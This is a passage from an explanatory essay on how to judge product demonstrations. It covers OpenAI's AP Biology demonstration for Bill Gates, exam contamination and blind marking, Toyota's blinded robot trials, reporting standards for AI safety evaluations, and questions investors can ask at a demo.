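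Even so, one completed run is weak evidence of reliability. The two races used different routes, so the rise from zero finishers to five is only a rough measure of progress. The desert also had no ordinary traffic, so in 2007 DARPA held a harder race on streets with other vehicles.

### Bill Gates's biology exam

In June 2022 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told OpenAI's leaders that he would pay attention once their model could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. According to his later post, *The Age of AI has Begun* (SHRM), Gates picked biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as facts, and he wanted a model that could answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. He expected this to take two or three years.

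OpenAI came back in early September and demonstrated an early GPT-4 to about 30 people at Gates's house. The model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert marked the exam and gave it a 5, the top score.

OpenAI's AP Biology demonstration was much better evidence than an ordinary launch video. The model took a complete exam, with 60 multiple-choice questions and six open-ended ones, so OpenAI probably did not pick out the easy questions. Each multiple-choice question had four options, so guessing would get an average of 15 right. If the questions were new to the model, its true success rate on similar ones was probably between 91% and nearly 100%.

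But OpenAI decided when to return, and could practise in private until it was confident. It also prepared specifically for biology, approaching Khan Academy, an educational nonprofit with thousands of biology questions, that summer. Its founder, Sal Khan, told Gates in *Episode 02* of Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates (2023) that OpenAI had wanted to make the model "really good at AP Biology" and had asked to use the questions to "either evaluate or train" it. In *Brave New Words* (2024), Khan mentions only evaluation.

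Using practice questions to measure progress is normal. If OpenAI also trained the model on them, it would have stretched Gates's condition by coaching the model for that type of exam, even if it kept the exam's own questions out of the training data. Khan's two accounts leave both possibilities open. Either way, the challenge shifted some of OpenAI's effort towards one exam, much as Uber's planned demonstrations shifted its engineers' effort towards a smooth ride.

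Models can also learn exam questions by accident, because their training text includes large parts of the web. OpenAI published GPT-4's results on many exams in March 2023. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) objected that outsiders could not easily check these results without the data, and cited evidence that some tests overlapped with the training data. The researchers gave GPT-4 an algorithms exam from their own university, and it scored 24 out of 40 points, about the same as the average student and 3.5 points more than its predecessor. That score was a real improvement, but much less impressive than 59 out of 60 on a different subject.

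They were also careful about marking. They copied the older model's answers onto an exam sheet and had them marked blind, so the marker did not know which sheet came from a machine. They skipped this step for GPT-4, so they described its score as only an estimate of what blind marking would have given. Gates's expert may have been equally strict, but a marker who knows that a machine wrote an essay can easily be too generous or too harsh.

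Khan's first look at GPT-4 shows how an audience can test a model without preparation. OpenAI's leaders showed him a question from the exam board's website, and the model chose the right answer. Khan wondered whether it had got lucky, so he asked it to explain the answer, then to say why the other options were wrong, and then to write a new question of the same kind, followed by ten more. A model that had only memorised the answer would have had trouble with these requests. Gates's demonstration included a similar question, about what to say to the father of a sick child, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*.

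Khan was amazed, but once he and his colleagues could use GPT-4 themselves, they began to find invented facts and mathematical errors. Everyone else could look for these errors after OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

### Six practices that make a demonstration more informative

Few audiences can organise a desert race, but they can ask for some of the same safeguards.

| Practice | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
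| --- | --- | --- |
| The audience chooses the inputs | Rehearsed inputs, replayed motions and memorised answers | The company limits what the audience may choose |
| The company counts every attempt | Choosing the best take or variant | It practises privately before the count begins |
| The footage is uncut and at true speed | Hidden delays and corrections | It films several uncut takes and publishes one |
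| The company discloses human help | Remote operation that looks like autonomy | Viewers miss the caption |
| Someone fixes the success criteria beforehand | Failures that the company later reclassifies as successes | The criteria are too easy |
| Outsiders repeat it on the released version | Special builds and mock-ups | The company later changes the product |

People invited to test a chatbot tend to ask the same few things, so a company can prepare for those. It is safer for the audience to bring a large set of inputs, such as 100 shirts from its own wardrobes, and draw 20 at random.

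A count of attempts is useful only if the audience knows when the counting started. The company can announce the date and number of runs in advance, then publish the results however they turn out. For models on a leaderboard, this would mean reporting every variant the company tested privately. That would go further than the "provisional" label Chatbot Arena's operators promised.

A disclosure of human help should include how often it happens. "Operators may assist" could describe a robot that needs help once a month or one that needs it every minute. Nate's investors also needed to know how often humans helped.

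Success criteria should leave the company little to interpret afterwards. Tesla's "zero notable incidents" would have been clearer as a count of crashes that caused more than a stated amount of damage. For the laundry robot, the audience might agree beforehand that a fold counts only if the shirt fits in a particular drawer.

A rerun by outsiders is more useful than any of the other practices because the company loses control of nearly everything. It also tends to come last. Reviewers could repeat Apple's Siri demonstrations only after customers had been waiting two years, and venture investors normally have to decide before a version is released. Their best substitutes are choosing the inputs and seeing the full count of attempts.

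### Toyota's blind robot trials

A company can also test its own product in a way that limits its ability to fool itself. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) did this at the Toyota Research Institute in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They studied robot arms that learn tasks from recordings of people controlling them. The team wanted to know whether it works better to train a separate program for each task, or to train one large program on many tasks (a "large behaviour model") and then train it further on the task they need.

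Researchers trained large robot-control programs on almost 1,700 hours of robot data and compared them with single-task programs in about 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real-robot trials, the programs ran in random order, and the person running the robot did not know which one was in control.

Blinding matters because an operator who hopes for a good result may unintentionally put the cup in a slightly easier place or count a borderline attempt as a success. Running the two programs in random order means that changes during the day, such as fading light or a loosening gripper, should affect both about equally.

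The team made 50 attempts with each program on each real task, which is a lot for a robot video but still leaves room for luck. If two programs both succeed about half the time, their scores over 50 attempts each could easily differ by up to 20 percentage points by chance. That range grows to 44 points with ten attempts each and shrinks to about ten points with 200, the number the team used in simulation. Someone who sees one robot succeed seven times out of ten and another five times out of ten, and prefers the first, is therefore mostly responding to chance.

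After extra training, the large programs generally did better than the single-task ones and could learn new tasks with a third to a fifth as much data. Without it, they had no consistent advantage. Barreiros and colleagues also published that second result, which a company making a launch video would have been tempted to leave out.

An investor could learn more from this study than from clips of a robot setting a table. But the team chose the tasks and ran the trials in its own laboratory, so a buyer would still want someone else to repeat a few of the trials, preferably in a kitchen that nobody at Toyota had seen.

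### Reporting standards for AI models

Outsiders often can't watch an AI company's safety tests, so they have to rely on the report it publishes with a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for how these reports describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, companies should explain, among other things, how they built and scored each test, how they tried to get the best performance out of the model, and how people did on the same questions. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

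The points are for describing a test clearly, so a company could score well by clearly describing a poor test. That would still be an improvement, because experts reading the report could see that the test was poor and explain why.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the standard to grade three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three had gaps. Common weaknesses were the lack of example questions and of a detailed list of test conditions. The reports came out before the standard, so the companies can't be blamed for not following it. They were also among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse.

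More recent disclosure is uneven. OpenAI disclosed many of its test setups for GPT-6 Astra, but not how many questions it used to measure the model's hallucination rate. Outside testers need standards too, since the AI Security Institute did not mention the newer version in its first report on Claude Mythos Preview.

### Cost, secrets and rivals

Companies have reasonable objections to all this, starting with the time it takes. If each of Toyota's 1,800 real attempts took five minutes, including putting the objects back, the whole set took 150 hours, or about 19 working days on one robot. That is a significant amount of time, but Apple's engineers spent weeks on circuit boards solely to keep Jobs's finger from appearing on a screen. A careful test can take about as much work as careful staging, and captioning a video with its speed takes almost none.

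The objection is much stronger for failures that are rare and deadly. A start-up can't drive 275 million miles before its first funding round, but it can make a smaller claim, for example about minor crashes, and say that it does not yet know the death rate.

Trade secrets are usually a weaker excuse. A company can admit that its robot dropped three shirts out of 20 without explaining how it folded the other 17, and it can show investors its full records under a confidentiality agreement. But publishing a set of questions about biological weapons might help an attacker, and future models could memorise the answers. In that case, the company can publish a few harmless examples and let trusted outsiders examine the rest. Publishing a list of failures also has a real drawback, because competitors learn where the product is weak. But secrecy has drawbacks too. Apple's two chip suppliers could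 not solve a problem together because Apple had kept them apart.

The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not follow the same rules. A company that reports 17 successes in 20 attempts will be competing with one that shows a single flawless video. A careful viewer should trust the first company's report more, but many viewers, like the students in Hu and Ma's experiment, are swayed by a good performance. An honest company could therefore lose money, and it can't do much about that alone.

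Customers and investors can ask competing companies to demonstrate their products under the same conditions. Someone choosing between three robot companies can give all three the same 20 shirts on the same afternoon, as DARPA did on a larger scale with its 23 vehicles. Each company then knows that its rivals face the same test, and the customer or investor can reasonably be suspicious of one that refuses. Executives have even more power over their own teams, because they can ask for the full record and make sure nobody is punished for handing over a bad one.

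### Questions to ask at a demonstration

An executive or investor who has only a few minutes can still ask:

- How many times have you run this, including rehearsals, and what happened when it failed?
- May I choose the next input, and then see the same thing again?
- Could anyone have stepped in to help just now, and how often does someone do that in ordinary use?
- Will customers get this version, with the same equipment, settings and computing budget?
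- What did you decide beforehand would count as a failure?
- What did the team postpone or switch off to get this ready?
- Who outside the company has repeated it, and may I speak to them without you?
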